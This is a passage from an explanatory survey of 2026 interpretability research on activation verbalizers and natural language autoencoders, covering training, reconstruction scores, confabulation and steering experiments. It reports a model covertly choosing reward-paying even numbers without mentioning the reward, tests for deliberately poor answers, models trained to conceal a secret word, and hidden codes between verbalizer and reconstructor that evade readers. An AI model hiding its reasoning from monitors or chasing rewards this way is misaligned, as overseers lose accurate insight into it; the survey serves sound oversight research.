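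Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained them. It also needed less data, reaching 71 to 89 percent of its final scores with 0.8 percent of the training features, compared with 24 to 66 percent for Qwen. The text-only control does not apply to this task, because the explainer received a direction with no accompanying text. Copying the description of the most similar training feature worked less well than using the explainer, so the explainer had not simply memorised its training data.

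But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, explained Llama-3.1-8B just as well. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that the similarity between the two models' activations is what matters. Their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama support this. Its activations have more dimensions, so it needed a mapping to convert the smaller model's activations. When the researchers trained this mapping in advance to make the two models' activations match, the score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The remaining gap could mean that a model has a further advantage in explaining itself, or just that the mapping was imperfect.

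In May 2026 *Can LLMs Introspect?* made this point more generally. A model computes with its own system of representations, whereas another model first has to be aligned with that system. The paper argues that the advantage therefore follows from the architecture and does not show that the model can introspect in the psychological sense. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, but the claim is consistent with the results for Llama-3-8B and the trained mapping.

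It fits another of Li, Guo and colleagues' tasks less well. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained models to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. The explainers received only text, so they didn't have to interpret another model's activations. Qwen still predicted its own behaviour much better than Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's, with 83.4 percent of explanations exactly right compared with 58.1 percent. Without the training, Qwen got 8.9 percent right.

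This advantage may also arise because a trained copy of Qwen tends to answer questions as Qwen does. The copy could answer with and without the hint and compare its answers, so it would not need to observe how the hint acted inside the network. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes how a model could succeed in a similar experiment by working out what it would answer and reporting the result.

In a third task, the explainers received both text and an activation, and had to predict what Qwen would say after researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a different sentence. For example, in a sentence about capitals, the activations for "Paris" might be replaced with those for "Rome". The Qwen explainer was exactly right 64.0 percent of the time and the Llama explainer 54.1 percent.

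Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of "privileged". Li, Guo and colleagues say a model has privileged access if it explains itself better than other models explain it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information privileged if someone can obtain it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. A copy of the target could pass the first test without reporting anything that an observer couldn't learn from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* treats access to information beyond the input as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Every computation in a language model uses internal states, so to introspect, the model must also represent something about those states.

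The paper's own experiments show that apparent introspection can fail even the first requirement. In an earlier study by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences about ethical and unethical actions and learned to predict labels calculated from its own activations. Classifiers given only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted one set of these labels at least as well as the model did. With new labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to near that of always choosing the more common label.

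Another earlier experiment, by Lindsey at Anthropic, avoids this problem by adding a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. The prompt doesn't reveal the addition, so a correct report requires information from inside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added a condition in which the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported tampering with their activations in this condition too. They may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that their activations had changed.

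Whether the advantage counts as introspection matters little for building a verbalizer. A copy of the target, or a close relative, will probably read its activations best. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that LIT's accuracy on Llama's activations fell from 0.41–0.84 to 0.00–0.20 when Ministral read them. But a copy also shares most of the target's knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether an answer reflects the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's. Using an unrelated verbalizer would make this clearer but lose most of the accuracy.

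### Questions that suggest their answers

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong. The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when they have little basis for an answer. The researchers also found that the oracles could detect a model's false statements, but that simply prompting a model worked well too.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and tested whether they could detect when the model had deliberately given a poor answer for safety reasons. The question could be worded as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Simple rewordings like this shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. The activations were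 the same, so the shifts came from how the oracles responded to the wording.

The oracles also gave confident but made-up explanations. When the researchers asked about a response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle answered that the name "C4YOURSELF" had been chosen to be memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. In one test, some oracles first trained on millions of text-prediction examples produced attempts to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

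Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used only the LatentQA dataset for question-and-answer training, which probably made these problems worse. Oracles with broader training may be more stable, but any question can help a verbalizer guess plausibly. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the verbalizer can easily make up a "yes". A mention of Russian is better evidence when the investigator hasn't asked about it, because the question cannot have suggested it.

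## Natural language autoencoders (2026)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published natural language autoencoders in May 2026. In this method, a verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training favours text that lets the reconstructor closely recover the original activation. Apart from a first stage that uses summaries, nobody has to supply descriptions of what the activations contain. The method therefore largely avoids two requirements of activation oracles, which need training questions with known answers and an investigator who knows what to ask.

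Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The title refers to the idea in machine translation that a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had already sketched a similar system in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens.

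### English as the code

An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into a code and then reconstruct the input from that code. Designers restrict the code, for example by making it short, because otherwise the network could simply copy the input. A natural language autoencoder uses a passage of English as its code, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a long list of numbers.

The system uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target model, which stays unchanged. An activation makes the round trip in four steps:

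1. The target model reads a text, and the program saves the activation h for one token at one layer. For the main Claude experiments this layer was two-thirds of the way through the model. The program rescales h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a complete copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of a vector in four or five snippets. The activation takes the place of one token's vector in this prompt, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z.
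3. The reconstructor, a copy with the layers above the chosen one removed, reads z inside a second fixed prompt. The program takes its activation at the last token.
4. A learned matrix and offset convert that activation into the reconstruction ĥ.

Šekrst and Geld explain why the last step is necessary. The reconstructor's activation comes from a model that has just read a description, while h comes from a model that was reading the original text. The two activations lie in different regions of the same space, and the learned conversion maps the reconstructor's activation into the region where h lies.

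The length of the inserted vector also matters. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply the vector by a constant that makes it much longer than an ordinary token's vector. The 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer is a workable choice. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can interpret it, though they did not study this carefully.

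### Measuring the round trip

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

where E is the average over activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for them. The size of L is hard to judge alone, because activations that resemble one another are easy to approximate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained:

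FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error that results from guessing the mean every time.

Suppose there are only two activations, each with two numbers instead of thousands. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5).

| Original | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
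| Average | | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.50 = 0.52, so the reconstructions have about half the error of always predicting the mean.

Some papers report cosine similarity instead, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the squared error between vectors of length 1 equals 2(1 − cosine). The two reconstructions in the table have cosines of 0.80 and 0.96. Chalnev's system reached a cosine of about 0.8, or a squared error of about 0.4. The equivalent FVE is lower than the cosine, at most about 0.6, because the mean's error cannot exceed 1 for vectors of length 1. If the mean's error were 0.5, as in the table, the FVE would be only about 0.2.

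### A first stage of summaries

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model, and at first the verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points, save the activation at the last remaining token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text before the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

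For each summary, Claude is told to name the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, and to imagine what the model must be "thinking about" where the text is cut off. One passage about Korean history stops in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude says that the name "Joseon" needs completing, that the chronicle has just moved on to the following day's cabinet meeting, and that the style is formal and impersonal.

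Claude sees only the passage, not the activation, so at this stage the verbalizer learns what a well-informed reader would guess about a model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They hoped to limit the bias by using mainly web-like text rather than conversations, because such text contains no assistant whose motives Claude might imagine. The summaries are short paragraphs with topic headings, and this style persists through the rest of training.

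This first stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

### Two models, two kinds of training

The second stage uses no summaries. Each step of training has three parts:

1. Take a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write a group of explanations for each one.
2. Adjust the reconstructor so that its output for each explanation moves closer to the original activation.
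3. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with small reconstruction errors become more likely.

The reconstructor learns by regression to predict h from a finished explanation. Its error changes smoothly with its weights, so ordinary gradient training works.

The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the words it picks. That choice interrupts the gradient, for the reason that made generators hard to train without human-written explanations, so the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning. Its reward for explanation z is

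r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is highest when the reconstruction is exact. For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares explanations of the same activation with one another. Suppose the verbalizer writes four explanations, and their errors are 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. The average is 0.40. Training makes the first two explanations more likely and the last two less likely, with the strongest push on the first and the fourth. Comparing within a group matters because some activations are harder to describe than others, and an error of 0.40 might be excellent for one and poor for another.

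Both updates use the same batch, but neither backpropagates through the other model. During the verbalizer's update, the reconstructor stays fixed and is used to score the verbalizer's text. The reconstructor is then updated too, so over many steps it adapts to whatever the verbalizer tends to write.

In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the distance as the reward. They added the logarithm because Gemma 3 occasionally produced activations far longer than the rest, whose errors would otherwise have dominated. Rescaling every activation to length 1 later removed that problem. In informal trials without the logarithm, training was slower but the writing was clearly better at the same FVE.

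### The penalty for drifting

Nothing in the reconstruction error requires English. If the reconstructor learned that some odd string of characters meant "formal Korean history", the verbalizer could earn a high reward by writing that string. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

β · D_KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the first stage).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For the choice of the next token w it is

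D_KL = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w) / p₀(w)),

where p is the current probability and p₀ is the probability after the summary training. Suppose the verbalizer originally gave an ordinary word a probability of 0.99 and an odd string 0.01. If training raises the odd string to 0.10, the divergence is about 0.14. At 0.50 it is about 1.61. The verbalizer can change its wording a little at low cost, but it gains from a large departure only if the reconstruction improves by more than β times the divergence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* sets β to 0.01.

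According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the penalty keeps explanations fluent. Writing quality still declined steadily during training. The penalty does not favour true statements over false ones, since a false sentence in the style of Claude's summaries is as close to the starting point as a true one.

In the first stage, Chalnev used about 50,000 examples of questions about activations and of predicting nearby tokens instead of summaries. Chalnev also based the penalty on distance from the plain language model, without the inserted activation, so it favoured generally ordinary text over text in the style of a summary.

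### How much survives translation

The second stage raised the FVE of the Claude autoencoders to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps added about as much as going from 100 to 200.

Anthropic also released its training code and autoencoders for several open models, and others have since used the method. The page for one released verbalizer, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text used in training. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by an outside developer, ceselder, reports a similar final FVE for a newer model.

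| Target model | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | typically 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 |

The Gemma run took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The rows cannot be used to rank the models, because the developers used different layers, texts and amounts of training.

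*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that autoencoders lost little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had noticed the same thing informally. Developers therefore don't have to train a new autoencoder after every small update.

Chalnev tested a system built on Qwen3-8B by generating descriptions of 1,000 activations, turning each description back into a vector and looking for the nearest original activation. The nearest was the right one 95.7 percent of the time, so the descriptions were usually specific enough to identify the activation. Yet they often got details of the text wrong. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

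Chalnev then had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes trained on the activations themselves.

| Question about the text | From the description | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Is it positive? | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 50.7% | 99.5% |

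The language result was no better than guessing until Chalnev added other languages to the training text, which raised it to 78.5 percent. The arithmetic results were worse. For multiplications with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions contained the right answer, though about half had the right first digit. A probe at the same position identified the first digit every time, so the activation contained the digit even though the text often left it out.

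Chalnev calls these numbers early results, and they come from a small system whose descriptions are at most 128 tokens long. Anthropic's verbalizers write up to about 500 tokens. Still, a probe will probably work better for anyone who already knows which fact they want from an activation and has labelled examples to train the probe on.

### Five tests with known answers

A rising FVE shows that the reconstructor is getting better information. It does not show that a human reader is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built five tests around situations in which they could say in advance what an activation ought to encode. A grading model read the explanations and tried to recover the known answer. The tests covered, among other things:

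- traits of a user that the conversation implied, such as gender or occupation;
- whether the model had deliberately answered badly for safety reasons;
- the meaning of a hint in a series of multiple-choice questions.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the hint test in more detail. The model sees about 30 questions in which a black square marks one option. The square marks either a correct option every time or an incorrect one every time. The explanation passes if it conveys whether the marked options are correct or incorrect.

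During training, scores rose on all five tests for all three Claude models, but some gains were modest. On the classification test, the explanations for Opus 4.6 scored 83 percent before this training and 86 percent after it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the gain may be small because the activation lacks the information missing from the explanations, the test is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words.

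Reconstruction quality was also a poor predictor of test scores across models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but the best scores on four of the five tests. The three autoencoders had different training budgets and their target models differ in ability, so it is hard to tell why from this comparison.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on every one of these tests. The black squares, for instance, appear in the input text. Therefore, although the tests can show that explanations became more informative during training, as intended, they can't show that the explanations contain privileged information. The text-only controls had exposed this problem in earlier verbalizers.

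In a second experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether reconstruction training teaches a general skill of reading activations. They took verbalizers from four points in training and taught them to answer questions, as activation oracles do. All of them did better than an oracle that started from plain Opus 4.6. But the version with only the summary training sometimes did better than those with reinforcement learning, and models first trained to reproduce the preceding text, which takes less compute, were often just as good. Much of the benefit may come from any practice at turning activations into text.

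### Harder tests and more layers

In November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used questions that the target model cannot answer well from the text. They were about the age group of a blog post's author, the period of an old book, or the native language of an English learner who had written an essay. Qwen3-8B received either the text or an autoencoder's explanations of a few activations from the text. It did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

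The activations evidently contained clues that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But the verbalizer had first learned from summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have picked up a habit of remarking on style. Claude Opus 4.8 also answered much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone, so a strong reader might not have needed the explanations that helped a weak one.

The same paper made the hint test harder. It showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the explanation had to reveal whether the mark caused the error. The researchers determined this by removing the mark and asking again. The answer depends on what Qwen would have done without the mark, which the text does not contain.

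Scores on every test in the paper improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, scores on the new hint test stayed flat, while scores on identifying the period of old books and naming the technique behind a mathematical answer declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. The paper suggests that the verbalizer may drop information that helps a reader but contributes little to rebuilding the vector. Anthropic's original five tests, which used different questions and a shorter training run, had shown understanding and reconstruction improving together.

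The verbalizer may miss some information because it reads only one layer. In the November paper, it therefore received activations from 28 layers at once, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. These changes and a short final phase that rewarded accurate claims substantially improved most scores. The exceptions were the new hint test and the test of bloggers' ages.

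### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Since the reconstructor converts any text into an activation, researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the edit changes the target model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "a starving rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before writing any of the second line.

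They tested this suggestion as follows:

1. Copy the explanation and change every word connected with the rhyme: "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Run the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor, which gives ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit.
3. Subtract to get the direction of the edit, Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig.
4. Add this direction to the target model's own activation at the line break and let the model continue:

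h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 5, whatever the length of Δ. Adding the difference also introduces less reconstruction error than inserting the edited reconstruction directly. A reconstruction with an FVE of 0.7 is missing part of the original, but errors that both reconstructions share cancel in the subtraction.

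From α = 0.5 upwards, "rabbit" no longer appeared. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50 percent. They suggest that the plan may act mainly at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or only partly survive reconstruction.

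Directly replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. This supports the idea that the choice of layer was part of the difficulty.

The experiment shows that the direction obtained from the text influences what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the explanation described an actual plan. The edited text contained the words "mouse" and "house", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that the added vector may simply have made those words more likely. The outputs fit that interpretation fairly well. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit changed the ending without giving the model a new plan for a rhyming couplet.

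### From reward to penalty

Their other edit does not name the output. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. Without the code, it always gave an odd number. With the code, it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. But the explanations described even numbers as rewarded, raised the possibility of a test, and presented the model as still weighing odd against even.

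Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the token at the end of the code, where the explanations described the reward most clearly. They changed "reward" to "penalty", so phrases such as "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized", and computed the difference between the two reconstructions as before. They averaged this difference over five explanations of the same activation, added the result at that one token, and repeated the procedure ten times with fresh explanations. Odd answers became much more common. Random vectors had less effect, and the model still answered with a number every time.

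This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit never mentioned the behaviour that changed. If the vector had only promoted the words in the edit, the model would have written "penalty". Instead it produced more odd numbers, so the edit must have affected something the model uses to choose its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the situation before it chose a number.

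Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice but question the word "belief". In their view, adding the vector may simply have the same effect as a prompt which states that even numbers are penalised, because the vector conveys what the edited text means. The altered state could equally be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output. Comparison with random vectors can't distinguish between these possibilities, or rule out that any mention of a penalty would have made the model more careful to do what the user asked, which here meant giving an odd number. An edit that introduced a penalty for something unrelated would help check this.

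Small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, changed how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

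## What accurate reconstruction says about faithfulness (2026)

If a natural language autoencoder's reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text alone, the text must carry information about that activation, but it may not describe the activation correctly. Apart from the penalty for unusual wording, the verbalizer gets the same reward for two texts with equally good reconstructions, even if one is true and the other false. Only experiments can settle how often the rewarded text is false, and several groups ran them in 2026.

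### Rewording the explanations

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a hidden code, in which the order of the snippets or an odd synonym carries information that no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

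Two other rewrites lowered reconstruction accuracy substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both rewrites remove information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a hidden code in the explanations. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so if removing them makes the reconstruction worse, some false claims may have been helping it.

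Rewording an explanation exposes a code only if the code depends on the wording. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a letter from Portugal" whenever the passage is about banking. A French translation would still mention a letter from Portugal, and a reconstructor that had learned the convention could still recover the banking topic. Detecting this kind of code requires checking whether the explanation's claims are true.

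### How many claims are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split Opus 4.6's explanations into claims about the input and check each one. The input supported 64 percent of the claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named people or other entities, and 24 percent of those about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not name. Most false claims were similarly related to their passages. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

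The researchers generated explanations for each of the last ten tokens of a passage. Claims about the final token were more often true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

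Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not observe a decrease in confabulation with further training, although one might be expected if true claims help more. Their check also covers only claims about the input. A claim such as "the model suspects a trick" is about the model's own processing, so it cannot be checked against a passage in the input.

The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models make even more false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check explanations from four of these autoencoders. Of the claims in the explanations, 76 to 93 percent were unsupported or contradicted by the source, and these claims made up 55 to 75 percent of the text. For example, one source gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation gave the names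 Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

Yet a judge that saw only the explanations from these same four autoencoders picked the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96.6 percent of the time. An explanation can therefore reliably single out a passage even when most of its claims about the passage are wrong.

Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Their combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects correlated with the FVE during training at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 respectively, so explanations got worse as reconstruction improved. Both quantities change during training, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But in these models, a rising FVE doesn't indicate that explanations are becoming more accurate.

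### Starting from false statements

Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 experiment on how much explanations depend on the summaries used in the first stage of training. The experimenters asked Claude for statements that were related to each passage but entirely false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The experimenters trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B on these statements, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. A control run started from ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the claims in explanations of 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit.

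| Summaries in the first stage | FVE after the first stage | Final FVE | Accurate claims after the first stage | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3 percent of the second verbalizer's claims were still false as statements about the passage. The control's claims became less accurate during the same training, and only 7.6 percent were accurate at the end. This agrees well with Lek and colleagues' finding that 92.6 percent of claims from the released autoencoder for the same model were unsupported or contradicted.

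The experimenters proposed two causes. First, a few true fragments may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude wrote false statements, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, as did the trained verbalizers. Earlier work had found that removing the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraphs of ordinary summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

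*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* supports this interpretation. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. For small models like this one, copying the end of the passage may account for most of a typical score.

The second proposed cause is that the false statements vary regularly with the passage, as in the example of the letter from Portugal, so a reconstructor could learn the pattern and infer the real topic from the false statement. The experimenters compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model with a preference for a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. No experiment isolated this cause, and the score of 0.67 from final paragraphs leaves little for it to explain, though both causes could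 operate together.

In other runs, the experimenters had every summary end with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, mentions fell to 9 percent of explanations after 100 rounds and 0.6 percent after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that did not help reconstruction wasted space. Training quickly removed useless text but kept false text that was useful or attached to something useful.

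These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, so the result may not carry over to large models. But the FVE for Opus 4.6 was about 0.61, lower than for either verbalizer in these experiments, so FVE did not predict which explanations were more accurate.

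### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The distinction Šekrst and Geld drew in October 2026 between identifying an activation and explaining it helps to make sense of these results. A text can pick out an activation from others without correctly explaining what it does. In their example, a text lists words that go with an activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

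For example, suppose the bank's classifier, which decides by postcode, has only two possible activations. It computes (1, 0) for applicants from the northern district, whom it refuses, and (0, 1) for applicants from the south, whom it approves. The reconstructor memorises which text goes with which activation, like a code book.

| Text for (1, 0) | Text for (0, 1) | FVE | Is the text true? |
|---|---|---|---|
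| "Northern postcode" | "Southern postcode" | 1 | Yes |
| "Income too low" | "Income high enough" | 1 | No |
| "Bagh" | "Kel" | 1 | It means nothing |
| "Has a postcode" | "Has a postcode" | 0 | Yes |

The false texts about income, and even the nonsense words, give perfect reconstructions because each text goes with exactly one activation. "Has a postcode" is true of everyone, so the reconstructor can only predict the mean. FVE therefore doesn't measure whether a text is true.

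Real reconstructors already understand English, which should make arbitrary codes less likely than in the example. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that codes still develop in a simplified setting. Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates with blanks, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer filled some blanks with false words that the reconstructor relied on.

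Dingeto detected these codes by changing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had been trained separately, without the first pair's texts. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been weaker, the true claims would have lost their effect too. One code filled a blank whose value came later in the text than the activation, so the activation could not have contained that value.

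Dingeto applied the same method to Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and found that only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but got much worse when the content words were masked, which suggests that the score depended mostly on the general topic. Many of the specific facts also seem to have been missing from the activation, since linear probes could rarely find them there.

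Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment similarly. They argue that if reconstruction depended on the claims being true, false claims should help equally little whether or not they are related to the passage. Related false claims helped more, so the reconstructor seems to respond to closeness to the topic. True claims may have helped most simply because they tend to be closest to it.

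To find out what an activation does, researchers can change it and see how the output changes. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld point out that "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both refer to Texas, but only the second explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

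They suggest a version of this test for autoencoders that takes little effort. A researcher edits the part of a text that explains what the activation does, then steers the target model with the difference between the original and edited texts' reconstructions, as Anthropic did with the rabbit and the mouse. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for that part of the text. If the reconstruction does change, the researcher can check whether the model's behaviour changes as the text implies.

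With the bank's code book, a false text can pass this test too. Replacing "Income too low" with "Income high enough" turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the classifier approves the applicant, as the false text implies. Only changing the income on the application would reveal the error. Šekrst and Geld say that an independent check must be one that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training. Their shortcut doesn't fully meet this condition, because it relies on the reconstructor that was trained with the verbalizer.

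They also want developers to report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and to publish the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing. Separate reporting would show which claims the score supports. The minimum is harder to justify, because claims about processing are harder to check but might not be false more often.

Identification is enough for some purposes. An investigator looking for a secret word, for example, doesn't need to know what an activation does with it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used models that other researchers had trained to conceal such a word. Subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's and describing the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

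### Unspoken steps in mathematics

A harder test is whether explanations can reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (June 2026), Hu and Greenblatt gave three open models about 900 school math competition problems and had them answer immediately, without written steps. Anthropic's released verbalizers described the activation at the last token before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded whether the descriptions contained the model's answer, a method and intermediate values.

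The table covers the 123 easiest problems for the two models with the better verbalizers. Each model solved 45 of them.

| Content of the description | Gemma, correct answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
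| Looks at all like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

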